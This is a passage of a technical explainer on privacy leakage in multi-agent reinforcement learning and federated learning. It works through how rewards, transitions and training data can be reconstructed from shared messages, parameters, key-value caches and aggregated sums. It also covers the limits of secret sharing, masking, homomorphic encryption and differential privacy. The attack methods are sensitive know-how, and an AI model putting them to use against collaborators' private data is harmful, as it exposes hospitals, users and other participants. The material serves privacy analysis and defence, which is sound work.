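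A recipient can learn more from $m_i$ by combining it with other information. If the north robot sometimes meets the south robot waiting at the lift, it can note which values of $m_i$ the south robot later sends for those steps, and look for similar values from times when the south robot was out of sight. When the network takes only the current observation as input, two identical transitions in a batch give identical messages, so the recipient learns that the robot did the same thing twice without learning what it did. At the last step of a run there is no next state, so $m_i$ is minus the Q-value of the final action. All of this is weak evidence, and it becomes less reliable as the network changes during training.

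A recipient who knows the sender's network has a much better chance of inferring the sender's data. Teams of similar agents often train one shared set of weights, and agents with separate networks may still start from the same weights. With the weights, the recipient can guess a transition, compute the $m_i$ it would produce, and compare the result with the message.

Suppose a robot's observation (its position and current order) can take 1,000 values, it has three actions, and each action can lead to five next observations. That makes 15,000 candidate transitions. If messages lie between −1 and 1 and have five decimal places, there are about 200,000 possible messages. If the candidates were spread evenly over these messages, an average of 0.075 wrong candidates would match any one message, so the true transition would usually be the only match.

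In the algorithm of Gohari and colleagues, a recipient can infer an agent's route one step at a time even if the agent uses its whole history, because the agents train on whole episodes and the messages for successive steps belong together. With 15 possible continuations per step, ten steps allow about 577 billion histories, but the recipient doesn't have to search them all. If it knows that the run began at the loading bay, it has 15 candidates for the first step and, once it has identified that step, 15 for the next.

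The same test cannot reconstruct camera images, because a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers and a vast number of pictures would produce the same $m_i$. It still works for membership inference, because someone who already holds a particular picture, and knows or guesses the rest of the transition, can check whether it produces $m_i$. Under the same assumptions, a wrong picture would match by chance about once in 200,000 tries.

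These figures come from counting, not from an attack on a trained team. They also omit the additional leakage from sharing weights. To keep their weights identical, the agents must also exchange gradients or parameters, and a gradient reveals far more than $m_i$ does.

### How a critic's parameters carry a reward

In the networked actor-critic of Zhang and colleagues, only the rewards are private. A hospital's reward might encode its priorities, such as how much more it values a blood sample than clean linen. The agents are trained to maximise the average reward, so each needs an estimate of it.

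In one of their two algorithms, each agent keeps a list of parameters $\lambda$ that predicts the average reward. With a linear model, the prediction is $f \cdot \lambda$, where $f$ is a list of features describing the state and the joint action. After receiving its own reward $r$, the agent makes a private update,

$$\tilde\lambda = \lambda + \beta\,(r - f \cdot \lambda)\, f$$

where $\beta$ is the step size. It then sends $\tilde\lambda$ to its neighbours and replaces its own parameters with a weighted average of what it has received and what it sent. Zhang and colleagues point out that no agent transmits its reward, and hold that the estimate "can not recover the individual reward function" of the others.

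The estimate on which the agents finally agree describes their average, and in a team of three or more, an average doesn't determine the individual values. The messages can reveal more about each agent, because an agent sends each one after its private update and before any averaging.

Suppose the features are (1, 2), the step size is 0.1, and a neighbour's parameters move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.7). The change is (0.1, 0.2), which is 0.1 × 1.0 × (1, 2), so the prediction error was 1.0. The prediction from the old parameters was 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, so the neighbour's reward was 2.5.

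An observer knows everything in this calculation except perhaps the old parameters. It sees the state and the actions, and it knows the step size and the features because all agents share them. *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) notes that the agents must use the same features, since otherwise their parameters could not converge to a common value. The paper studies a malicious agent that steers the other agents towards its own goal, but it also describes the averaging step as giving agents information about each other's "encoded rewards". An observer that knows the old parameters can decode a reward with one subtraction and one division.

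The same algorithm also leaks the reward more directly, because each agent sends a running average of its reward, $\tilde\mu = (1-\beta)\mu + \beta r$. If the old average $\mu$ was 1.5, the step size $\beta$ is 0.1 and the message $\tilde\mu$ is 1.6, the reward was (1.6 − 0.9 × 1.5) / 0.1 = 2.5. The observer doesn't need the features for this calculation.

The other algorithm of Zhang and colleagues keeps the running average private and sends only the critic's parameters. An observer can work out the reward minus the running average from the change in these parameters, because it can compute the Q-values itself and subtract them. Each step changes the running average by $\beta$ times this difference, so the observer needs only the average's starting value to recover the reward at every step. It knows that value if every agent starts the average at zero.

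Each message reveals one reward, for one state and one joint action. An observer that records these messages gradually learns the neighbour's reward function for every situation the team has met. The algorithm was supposed to keep that function private.

### Knowing the parameters before the step

The attack requires the neighbour's parameters from just before its private update. At the start of training, the observer often knows these because all agents begin with the same values. Later, they are a weighted average of the messages that the neighbour and its own neighbours sent in the previous round. An observer who receives all those messages and knows the weights can compute the average. If all three robots communicate with one another, each receives all the messages and can always do this.

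An observer who misses some messages could substitute its own parameters for the missing ones, since averaging keeps the agents' parameters close together. In the example above, an observer whose own parameters are (0.51, 0.51) would estimate the reward by least squares as 2.47, close to the true 2.5. With a step size of 0.01, the same difference between the agents' parameters would lower the estimate to 1.93. The substitution is useful only while this difference is much smaller than the change made by one private update.

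More recent work hasn't closed this gap. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) describes rewards as private, but its agents still send their parameters between the private update and the averaging. The method is designed to withstand attackers who alter messages on some of the links. Each agent forwards its neighbours' messages, and recipients compare copies that arrived by different routes. Forwarding lets each agent read parameters from two links away, but it also brings those parameters into the averages, so an observer needs more messages to reconstruct a neighbour's starting point. If no two agents are more than two links apart, every agent receives all the messages needed, and the averaging weights are fixed in advance.

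Research on *average consensus* had already identified the condition. There, each node of a network holds a private number, and the nodes compute the average by exchanging messages with their neighbours. *Privacy-Preserving Average Consensus via State Decomposition* (2019) notes that two earlier privacy schemes do not allow a curious node to have direct links to both another node and all of that node's neighbours. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Consensus* (2017) notes the same restriction in earlier approaches.

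Both papers propose protocols that tolerate such an observer, provided the target has at least one neighbour who does not collude with the observer. The proof for state decomposition shows why that neighbour matters. Suppose Alice, the target, holds 4 and her neighbour Bob holds 6. If Alice had held 7 and Bob 3, the average would be the same, and the protocol could have sent the curious node the same messages. The curious node therefore cannot narrow Alice's number down even to a range. This argument fails if Bob shares his number with the curious node, because his number has to change to offset the change in Alice's.

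*Dynamics Based Privacy Protection for Average Consensus on Directed Graphs* (2018) proves that its protocol protects a node's privacy if one of its neighbours stays outside the colluding group, and that privacy can fail otherwise. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Average Consensus* (2017) describes the simplest failure, in which Alice has only one neighbour. That neighbour knows every change to Alice's value, because each one resulted from an exchange between them. It also knows the final value, which is the same for all nodes, so it can subtract the changes to recover Alice's starting value.

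These protocols hide a number that each node enters once, at the start, whereas in actor-critic training a new reward enters at every step. The standard networked algorithm also has no such protection, so an observer who receives messages from a neighbour and from all of that neighbour's neighbours can recover the neighbour's rewards without collusion.

### Recovering the data of agents who never send the attacker anything

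An agent's distance from an attacker may not protect its values, even though they mix with many others on the way. *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* (El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet, 2024) shows that an attacker can undo repeated averaging with school algebra.

Suppose the north and south robots can each reach only the middle one. The private numbers are 3 for north, 6 for middle and 12 for south. In the first round the middle robot sends north its number, 6. It then averages the three numbers with equal weights and gets 7, which it sends in the second round. North knows that

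$$\tfrac13 (3 + 6 + x) = 7$$

and so learns that south's number is 12, although south has never sent it a message.

The general attack turns every message into such an equation. The *gossip matrix* $W$ lists the weights with which each node averages its neighbours' values, so after $t$ rounds each node holds a combination of all the private numbers, with coefficients given by $W^t$. The attacker stacks the coefficients of every message it receives into a matrix $K$ and the messages themselves into a list $Y$, then applies Gaussian elimination to $KX = Y$, where $X$ is the list of private numbers. Some rows of the result contain a single unknown, which reveals one node's number exactly. The other rows link several unknowns, for example by giving only their sum.

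The matrix $K$ depends on the network and not on the data, so an attacker can work out in advance which nodes it will be able to expose. A team can run the same check on its network before training. Simple rules of thumb don't replace the calculation. In one four-node network that El Mrini and colleagues examined, half of the nodes were reconstructible. Adding a fifth node made all of them reconstructible, while adding it in a different place sharply reduced the share.

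On random networks, one attacker typically recovered many nodes well beyond its own neighbours. The share recovered rose with the number of links and with the number of attackers, up to the maximum of three tested. On Facebook friendship networks, the attacker usually exposed the large majority of its own community and sometimes exposed members of others. In a network of 148 people, the number of an attacker's direct links predicted its reach with a rank correlation of 0.94. On a network of 50 nodes, the attack recovered everything it could within eight rounds.

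All this assumes that the attacker knows the network and the weights. El Mrini and colleagues defend the assumption partly by arguing that collaborations between institutions such as hospitals are usually public. Cryptography that let each node learn only the weighted sum of its neighbours' values might not prevent the attack. The attacker would be in the same position as a node with a single neighbour, and in their experiments such a node could still expose many others.

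### When the private part changes at every step

Learning is harder to attack than averaging because each node adds a new gradient in every round. In *decentralised gradient descent*, a node takes a gradient step on its own data, sends the result to its neighbours and averages what it receives. Over ten rounds, 15 nodes compute 150 gradients, but an attacker with three neighbours receives only 30 messages.

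El Mrini and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that each node's gradient varies only slightly, and randomly, around a fixed value. The attacker removes its own contributions from the messages, estimates the fixed gradients by least squares, and applies an ordinary gradient inversion attack to each one. The researchers treat the assumption as an approximation that works when gradients change slowly.

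The first test of the attack used a network of 15 Florentine families linked by marriage in the fifteenth century. Each node held a CIFAR-10 photograph and trained a simple classifier whose input can be computed directly from its gradient. Most nodes, except those at the edge, could recover a large share of the others' pictures. The criterion for recovery was lenient, since it required only a peak signal-to-noise ratio above 10, which allows a typical pixel error of about a third of the brightness range. Another test used a line of 31 nodes with the attacker at one end. With the simple classifier, the attacker obtained informative pictures from nodes up to 28 links away. With a small convolutional network and handwritten digits, it did so from up to 26 links away.

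The conditions favoured the attacker. Each node held a single example, the attack on photographs began when the model was close to convergence, and the learning rates were tiny (10⁻⁵ on the Florentine network and 10⁻⁶ for the digits). With a larger learning rate, the gradients changed too much between rounds and reconstruction failed. The attack shows that distance alone doesn't protect data, but other decentralised systems may leak less. If nodes average several times between gradient steps, as is common, the attack becomes easier because the gradients stay constant in the meantime, which moves the problem back towards plain averaging.

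Rewards also change at every step, but every agent in a networked critic sees the state and the actions. The attacker therefore knows the direction in which each private update moved the parameters, which is not the case for gradient descent on private photographs, and only the size of the update is unknown.

Suppose the three robots start with parameters (0, 0), a step size of 0.1 and the same links as before. In the first step the features are (1, 2) and the rewards are 1 for north, 2 for middle and 3 for south. The middle robot sends (0.2, 0.4), which reveals its reward. It then averages the three sets of parameters, which happens to give (0.2, 0.4) again. In the second step the features are (1, 0). The middle robot receives a reward of 1.2 and sends (0.3, 0.4).

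The second feature was zero this time, so the 0.4 in that message is still the average from the first step. North contributed 0.2 and middle 0.4, so south must have contributed 0.6, which makes south's reward 0.6 / (0.1 × 2) = 3. The method needs a known starting point and features that differ enough between steps to separate each step's contribution. When it works, it recovers the exact reward of a robot two links away, without assuming that rewards stay constant.

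### Language-model agents that share internal states

Some systems of language-model agents exchange *key-value caches*, the vectors that a model stores for each piece of text it has read, instead of text. In one test, this made a team about four times as fast as exchanging text. However, a cache can also expose private information to its recipient. *LCGuard* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a decoder to reconstruct an agent's sensitive input from the caches and asking a language model whether the result meant the same as the original. In a chain of four agents built on the open model Qwen3-4B, the decoder succeeded in 87.1% of cases. Training the agents to avoid disclosures in their output lowered this only to 84.5%. Adding random noise to the caches lowered it to 33.2%, but the helpfulness score fell from 0.78 to 0.29. The paper's own defense learns to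 transform the cache before sending it, in competition with a decoder that tries to undo the protection. This lowered the success rate to 21.6% and kept helpfulness at 0.71. The defense has no proof of security, and it weakens against better attackers. In a separate test at a milder setting, the success rate rose from 28.5% with a small decoder to 36.5% with a large one.

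## What encryption is proved to hide, and where the proof stops

The robots in a value decomposition network need only the sum of their messages $m_i$, so each robot can keep its own message secret if the team can add numbers without revealing them. Gohari and colleagues do this with secret sharing. Federated learning uses secure aggregation, which can handle long updates and unreliable devices. Homomorphic encryption can also add hidden numbers. Cryptographers have proved that such methods reveal nothing about the numbers except their sum. The proofs don't limit what an attacker can infer from the sum, and they assume that the attacker can't influence the numbers.

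### Adding numbers in random pieces

Suppose the north, middle and south robots hold the numbers 12, 30 and 7. They calculate modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101, so 113 becomes 12. North splits its number into three shares. It picks two at random between 0 and 100, say 40 and 55, and then chooses the third, 18, so that all three add up to 12 modulo 101. It keeps the first share, sends the second to middle and sends the third to south. The other two robots split their numbers in the same way.

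| | North holds | Middle holds | South holds | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of north's 12 | 40 | 55 | 18 | 12 |
| Shares of middle's 30 | 70 | 25 | 36 | 30 |
| Shares of south's 7 | 9 | 60 | 39 | 7 |
| Total of the column | 18 | 39 | 93 | 49 |

Each robot adds up the shares it holds and broadcasts the total. The three totals add up to 150, which is 49 modulo 101, and 49 is the sum of 12, 30 and 7.

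A single share gives no information about the number behind it. North holds one share of middle's number, 70, and for every possible number from 0 to 100, equally many pairs of other shares would fit. Even two shares leave all 101 numbers equally likely, however much computing power the attacker has.

The broadcast totals add only information that the sum reveals anyway. If north and south pool their knowledge, they can subtract their own shares, 55 and 60, from middle's total of 39 to get the missing share, 25, which gives them middle's number, 30. They could have found it more easily by subtracting their own numbers, 12 and 7, from the sum, 49.

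Q-values are fractions and can be negative, so the robots first turn them into whole numbers. With one decimal place, the messages −0.5, 0.2 and −0.4 from the earlier example become −5, 2 and −4, or 96, 2 and 97 modulo 101. Their sum modulo 101 is 94. Results above half of 101 count as negative, so the robots read 94 as 94 − 101 = −7, which converts back to −0.7. A real system keeps more decimal places and uses a much larger modulus, so that the true sum never wraps around.

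The method needs a private link between every two robots and needs every robot to finish. If south loses its connection after handing out its shares, north and middle can't complete the sum. A robot that broadcasts a false total spoils the result for everyone, but it learns nothing extra by doing so.

### Masks that cancel

Secret sharing works well for a few agents that exchange single numbers. With 1,000 phones and an update of a million parameters, each phone would have to send 999 shares, each as long as the update. Bonawitz and colleagues proposed a protocol for federated learning in 2017 that sends less data, and Bell and colleagues refined it in 2020. Both protocols hide the updates with masks, random numbers that cancel when the server adds up the masked updates.

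Suppose the three hospitals hold the values 12, 30 and 7. North and middle agree on the mask 20, north and south on 50, and middle and south on 33. In each pair, the first adds the mask and the second subtracts it:

- North sends 12 + 20 + 50 = 82.
- Middle sends 30 − 20 + 33 = 43.
- South sends 7 − 50 − 33 = −76, which is 25 modulo 101.

The server adds 82, 43 and 25 and again gets 150, or 49 modulo 101.

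Any two hospitals can agree on a mask without sending it to each other. Each publishes a public key, and both compute the same secret, each using its own private key and the other's public key (a Diffie–Hellman key exchange). The server forwards the public keys but can't compute the secret from them. A pseudorandom generator stretches the secret into a mask as long as the update. Unlike secret sharing's guarantee, this one holds only against attackers who can't break the key exchange or the generator.

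Phones often lose their connection mid-round. If south drops out before sending anything, the server has 82 + 43, which is 24 modulo 101 and still contains the masks 50 and 33 that south would have cancelled. *Flamingo* (Ma, Woods and colleagues, 2023) explains that in the protocol of Bell and colleagues, every client prepares for this by splitting its private key among other clients at the start, using Shamir's secret sharing.

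Shamir's scheme splits a secret into pieces so that a chosen number of them can rebuild it. To share the number 7 so that any two of three clients can recover it, south draws a random straight line that starts at 7, such as $7 + 20x$, and hands out its heights at $x = 1$, 2 and 3, which are 27, 47 and 67. Any two points determine the line, and so its starting height. A line from any starting height can pass through a single point, so one piece reveals nothing about the secret. Once enough clients have sent their pieces of south's key, the server rebuilds the key, computes the masks and subtracts them. The result is 24 − 83 = −59, or 42 modulo 101, the sum of north's 12 and middle's 30.

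This repair can expose south's update if south was only slow. If its masked value of 25 arrives after the server has rebuilt the masks, the server can compute 25 + 83 = 108, which is 7 modulo 101, and so recover the update. Each client therefore adds a second mask of its own and shares the key to it in the same way. If a client drops out, the others help the server remove its pairwise masks. If its update arrives, they help remove its individual mask instead. They must never do both for the same client. A malicious server could try to get both by telling some clients that south had dropped out and others that it had not, so the stronger version of the protocol makes the clients compare what the server told them before they release anything.

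### Adding numbers under encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets the server add encrypted values without decrypting them. One example is a version of ElGamal encryption. All calculations are again modulo 101.

The key holder chooses a private key, 5, and publishes $2^5 = 32$. To encrypt a number $x$, a client picks a random number $w$ and sends the pair

$$(2^w,\; 2^x \cdot 32^w)$$

North encrypts 3 with $w = 2$ and gets (4, 11). Middle encrypts 4 with $w = 1$ and gets (2, 7). The server, which doesn't know the private key, multiplies the two pairs entry by entry and gets (8, 77). Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so this pair is an encryption of 3 + 4.

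To decrypt it, the key holder computes $8^5 = 44$ and divides 77 by 44. The answer is 27, since 27 × 44 leaves a remainder of 77 when divided by 101. The key holder then looks for the power of 2 that equals 27 and finds $2^7 = 128 = 27$, so the sum is 7. Finding this exponent is called computing a *discrete logarithm*. It is easy when the sum is small enough to try every possibility, but infeasible for large random exponents in the much bigger number systems that cryptographers use.

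The protection depends on who has the private key. If the server has it, the encryption protects the updates only from outsiders. If the clients all have the same key and the server doesn't, the server adds the updates without being able to read them and returns an encrypted sum. An attacker with only the ciphertexts has no gradient to invert, whether it came from a photograph or a robot's transition. But if a single client passes the key to the server, the server can decrypt everyone's updates.

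The clients can also split the key so that nobody holds all of it. Ma and colleagues split it among a small group of randomly chosen clients, the *decryptors*. Each decryptor uses its piece to partially decrypt a message, and the server combines the partial results without seeing the key. Only the short seeds from which clients generate their masks go through this procedure, so the long updates need no public-key encryption.

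Encrypting all of training takes much more computation than encrypting a sum. In *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) considered even the best implementations at the time too slow for practical use. In *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need*, Gilbert (2022) adds that they make poor use of specialised chips.

### How many participants may collude

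Security proofs of this kind compare a protocol with an ideal arrangement in which a trusted party collects the numbers and announces only their sum. The protocol is secure if an attacker learns no more from it than from the ideal arrangement. The proofs differ in how many participants may work with the attacker.

| Method | Colluders the proof tolerates | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Additive secret sharing | Any group, but if it includes all agents except one, the sum gives away that agent's value | Private links; nobody drops out |
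| Protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues | The server and fewer than a third of the clients | A trustworthy directory of public keys |
| Flamingo | The server and a fixed fraction of all clients | The same directory, a trusted random seed, and limits on malicious and absent decryptors |
| Homomorphic encryption with one key for all clients | No client may collude with the server | Clients can't intercept each other's ciphertexts |

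The limits matter most in small groups. A proof that assumes fewer than a third of participants collude covers up to 333 colluders among 1,000 phones and three among ten hospitals, but none among three hospitals.

Even when the limits hold, the sum may cover fewer clients than the server selected. Suppose a server running Flamingo selects 5,000 clients, of whom a fifth are malicious and another fifth may drop out. The proof guarantees that the server sees a single sum over at least 3,000 clients. Ma and colleagues calculate that under the same conditions, a malicious server could get two sums from Bell and colleagues' protocol, each over part of the clients.

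The directory of public keys is the weakest of these assumptions. Without it, a server could invent 999 clients, place one real phone among them and subtract the numbers it made up from the total to find the phone's. Pasquini and colleagues say a trusted directory is enough to rule this out. Gilbert objects that encryption ensures a message reaches a particular recipient but not that the recipient is trustworthy, and that whoever runs the directory might be bribed, compromised or impersonated. Three hospitals can avoid the problem by exchanging keys in person, but a phone's owner can't check who the other 999 clients are.

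### The cost of fresh masks, and a protocol that reused them

A mask can safely hide only one message. If north hides 12 and then 15 with the same mask of 70, it sends 82 and 85, and anyone who reads both learns that its value rose by 3. The protocol of Bell and colleagues therefore requires clients to set up new secrets in every round. Each sum takes six exchanges between the server and the clients, three of them for setup.

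Flamingo runs the setup only once. Each pair of clients keeps a long-term secret and combines it with the round number to produce a new mask. A sum then takes three exchanges, and only the first involves all the selected clients. In a simulated network, Ma and colleagues found that Flamingo computed ten sums three times as fast as the older protocol. Training a network on handwritten characters took about 40 minutes instead of roughly three and a half hours.

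Most of that time is spent waiting. In a 2023 measurement of a single sum over 1,000 clients with 16,000 numbers each, an ordinary client computed for 0.22 seconds, and a decryptor for another 0.66. The protocol added little traffic, since each extra ciphertext takes 64 bytes and an update can take hundreds of kilobytes. Ma and colleagues had in mind updates of 1,000 to 500,000 numbers, far fewer than a large language model has parameters, and the work of computing and sending a mask grows with the length of the update.

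MicroSecAgg, a 2024 protocol, also avoids repeating the setup. *Uncovering Attacks and Defenses in Secure Aggregation for Federated Deep Learning* (Zhang, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) points out that its clients use the same mask in every round. The paper describes an attacker who intercepts a client's messages from two rounds, computes the difference between the updates and applies a known inference attack to it.

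But the attack has a gap. A client in MicroSecAgg sends $H(k)^X$ instead of the masked update $X$, and the base $H(k)$ changes with the round number $k$. To subtract one round from another, the attacker must first find both exponents. The server also computes a discrete logarithm in each round, but only to recover a sum without masks, which is small enough to find by search. Recovering an exponent that includes a large random mask would require solving a problem that the protocol's security proof assumes to be infeasible. The critics assume the attacker has enough computing power to do this and report no experiment. Their remedy, a new mask for every round as in Flamingo, is still sensible because it removes the dependence on that problem being infeasible.

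### What the sum gives away

When the three robots learn that their numbers add up to 49, north can subtract its own 12 to find that the other two total 37. With only two robots, the same subtraction gives the teammate's exact number, so the encryption doesn't hide either robot's number from the other.

With three robots, how much north can learn from the 37 depends on what it already knows. In the earlier example, a robot that knew a teammate's network could test all 15,000 possible transitions against the message, and usually only one matched. If north knows both teammates' networks but sees only the sum of their messages, there are 225 million possible pairs of transitions and about 400,000 possible sums, so on average more than 500 pairs fit each sum. But if north can also see what middle is doing at that moment, it can compute middle's message, subtract it from the sum and test south's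 transitions one by one, as if south had sent its message openly.

Sums of model updates raise the same question. Pasquini and colleagues distinguish two benefits that people expect from secure aggregation. Summing should mix the updates so that no individual example stands out, and the server should be unable to trace anything it does extract to a particular client. Summing provides the first benefit only to a degree, because gradient inversion can still be applied to the sum, as it can to any large batch.

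*Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) proposes a protocol that needs less communication and computation, and tests it against membership inference. An attacker looked at one client's model, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, and guessed which photographs the client had used. With plain federated averaging, 61% to 70% of the photographs the attacker picked had been used. With secure aggregation, the figure was 49% to 50%, no better than chance. This confirms that a masked update looks random, but the attacker never tried to use the sum of the updates, which the server always receives.

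*How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, to measure what the sum reveals about one client. The other clients' updates take the place of added noise. Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, tested how well this accidental noise hides a client's update. In their test, the server sees the exact sum from a single round and must decide which of two candidate updates the client sent.

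The server treats the total of the other clients' updates as random noise with a bell-shaped distribution, whose average and spread it can estimate from sample updates. It subtracts each candidate from the sum and checks which remainder looks more like that noise. If the positions in the update are independent, the noise has variance 1 per client and the candidates differ by $a$ in every position, the theory measures how easily the server can tell them apart by

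$$\Delta = a \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the update and $n$ the number of other clients. The server's error rate, if it sets its threshold so that both kinds of mistake are equally common, is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $-\Delta/2$.

With 300 other clients and a difference of 4 per position, the server learns almost nothing from one position, because the noise there has a standard deviation of about 17. The weak evidence from each position adds up, however. With 100 positions, $\Delta$ is 2.3 and the server errs 12% of the time, and with 300 positions, $\Delta$ is 4 and it errs 2% of the time. A model with 100 times as many parameters would therefore need 100 times as many clients to hide one client equally well. Positions in real updates are correlated, so the effective length is smaller.

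Ngo and colleagues also ran the test on updates from federated averaging, using a dataset of personal records (ADULT) and one of handwritten digits. The server could keep both its false positives and its false negatives low in a single round. They assumed that the clients' updates were independent, which favours privacy because dependence would reveal more. However, they also favoured the attacker by giving it two exact candidates, selected to be as different as possible. To use this test to find out whether a hospital trained on a particular photograph, a server would need to know the rest of the hospital's data. The result therefore shows that secure aggregation offers no strong guarantee in the worst case, but it does not show that a typical client is easy to expose.

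### Combining the sums of many rounds

The security proof covers each round's sum separately, but a server keeps the sums from all rounds. Suppose a different two of the three hospitals take part in each round and their values stay the same. The server receives a sum of 42 from north and middle, 19 from north and south, and 37 from middle and south. Adding the first two sums and subtracting the third gives 24, which is twice north's value, so north's value is 12, middle's is 30 and south's is 7.

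Real updates change from round to round, so the server can only estimate each client's average contribution. The errors mount up when it does this for every parameter of a large model. Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, avoid most of them by estimating only what the attack needs. They call the attack PROLIN, and it has four steps:

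1. For every round, the server trains a small detector on similar data of its own. The detector reduces an update to one or a few numbers that tend to differ depending on whether a target record was in the training data.
2. It applies this reduction to the sum. Since the reduction is linear, the result is the sum of the clients' individual numbers.
3. It estimates each client's average number by regression, using its records of who took part in which round.
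4. It looks for the assignment of members and non-members that best explains all the sums.

Kerkouche and colleagues report that this method identified the clients holding a target record more accurately than a method that first estimates whole updates. The server follows the protocol, so no client can notice the attack. The detector works best early in training, when a single record still changes the update noticeably. The same method can find clients that send harmful updates, which secure aggregation would otherwise hide from an honest server.

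PROLIN works only if the same clients take part in several rounds, in changing combinations. Pasquini and colleagues, discussing an earlier attack of this type, note that in very large systems most phones take part only once. Three hospitals that all join every round don't meet the condition either, because the combination never changes. But if south misses one round, the sum falls from 49 to 42, and the difference suggests that south's value is 7.

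### A server that sends different models

The proofs for secure aggregation assume fixed inputs, but each client computes its update from the model that the server sends, so the server has some control over the numbers in the sum. Pasquini and colleagues showed that a malicious server can exploit this control without breaking any cryptography or colluding with any client.

The server sends the current model to one target client and altered models to everyone else. It designs the altered models so that training on them produces an update of zero, whatever data the client has. If north and middle contribute 0 and south, the target, contributes 7, the sum is 7, which is exactly south's update. The server can then apply gradient inversion to that update as if there were no secure aggregation. The attack needs only one round and works with any number of clients.

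Clients who receive such a model could notice that their updates are zero. A second version of the attack is harder to detect because it affects only a few parameters. The server prepares the target client's model so that these parameters receive a non-zero gradient only if a particular record is in the batch, and sends the other clients models in which the same parameters always receive a zero gradient. The rest of each update looks normal. In tests with the ResNet20 network on three image datasets, the server changed the behaviour of only two parameters. Its guesses about whether the target image was in the batch were about 99% accurate for batches of up to 128 images, and more than 96% accurate in the worst configuration. All its errors were false alarms, often caused by images that resembled the target.

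Pasquini and colleagues proposed making the masks depend on the model. Each pair of clients derives its mask from their common secret and the parameters they received. If everyone has the same model, the masks cancel as before. If south receives a different model, it derives masks of 81 and 64 where north and middle use 50 and 33. South then sends 7 − 81 − 64, or 64 modulo 101. The server adds 82, 43 and 64 and gets 88, a meaningless number. Ma and colleagues adopt the idea in Flamingo by adding a hash of the model, a short fingerprint that changes if any parameter does, to the seed for each mask. This requires no extra exchange between client and server.

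The remedy forces the server to send everyone the same model, but doesn't prevent that model from being malicious. A server could still send all clients a model that reacts to a particular record and learn that at least one of them has it. That may be harmless among a million phones, but with three hospitals it leaves only three candidates. The remedy also relies on the directory of public keys, and it doesn't fit *asynchronous* federated learning, in which the server deliberately combines updates that clients computed from different versions of the model. Pasquini and colleagues left that case open.

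Researchers disagree about how likely active attacks by the server are. Kerkouche and colleagues consider passive attacks more practical, because clients can detect or prevent active ones with cryptographic checks and the server's operator would risk its reputation. That argument holds only where clients run the checks.

### The model at the end

Training produces a model that people can use, so encryption has to end at some point. In ordinary federated learning, it ends after every round, when each client receives the new model and can work out the average update from it.

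*Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) treats leakage from the released result as a separate risk. Several institutions analyse immune cells from their own donors, and secure aggregation lets the coordinator see only the sum of their summaries. The released result is a small set of patterns that the donors have in common. An attacker who already has a person's measurements can check how well the patterns reproduce them, and they tend to fit better if that person contributed to the analysis. The paper scores this attack on 30 balanced splits of members and non-members, comparing what a coordinator could learn from each site's own patterns with what anyone could learn from the combined ones. Secure aggregation prevents the attack on each site's patterns, but the attack on the combined patterns remains possible unless the institutions change the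 result itself, for example by adding noise.

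## What added noise is proved to guarantee

Noise limits what even an authorised reader of the sum or the finished model can infer, which encryption does not. Differential privacy (DP) quantifies that limit by bounding how much the probability of any result can change when one record or participant changes.

### The definition, read as a limit on odds

A randomised computation $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one unit, such as one photograph, and any set $S$ of possible results,

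$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

In the example from *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (2024), a published count is at most 1.1 times as likely with Alice's record in the data as without it when $\delta = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. With $\delta$ still 0, the limit is 2.7 times at $\varepsilon = 1$ and about 22,000 times at $\varepsilon = 10$.

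The same factor limits how far an adversary's odds can move. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing a result are the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities in the definition. Suppose an adversary thinks it equally likely that the hospital did or did not train on a certain photograph. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the odds can rise from 1:1 to at most 2.7:1, which is 73% certainty. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, give the general rule. If the adversary's guess had probability $p$ of being right beforehand, its probability afterwards is at most

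$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 1/p}$$

An adversary who starts with a 1% probability of being right can therefore reach at most 2.7% at $\varepsilon = 1$. At $\varepsilon = 10$, one who starts at 50% can reach 99.995%, so a privacy budget that large offers practically no protection against a worst-case membership attack. The limit holds regardless of the adversary's computing power or other knowledge, but the starting probability $p$ already takes that knowledge into account.

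The term $\delta$ lets the limit fail with a small probability. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, prefer a $\delta$ smaller than one divided by the number of records. This is because a program that publishes each of 1,000 photographs, unaltered, with probability 0.001 satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 0.001$, even though on average it publishes one photograph in full.

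### DP-SGD, step by step

Abadi and colleagues adapted the usual training procedure, stochastic gradient descent, to meet this definition. Each step of their algorithm, DP-SGD, works as follows:

1. **Sampling.** Pick each training example independently with a small probability $q$.
2. **Clipping.** Compute the gradient of each picked example separately. If it is longer than a fixed length $C$, shrink it to length $C$.
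3. **Noise.** Add up the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every entry of the sum.
4. **Update.** Divide by the expected batch size and change the model as usual.

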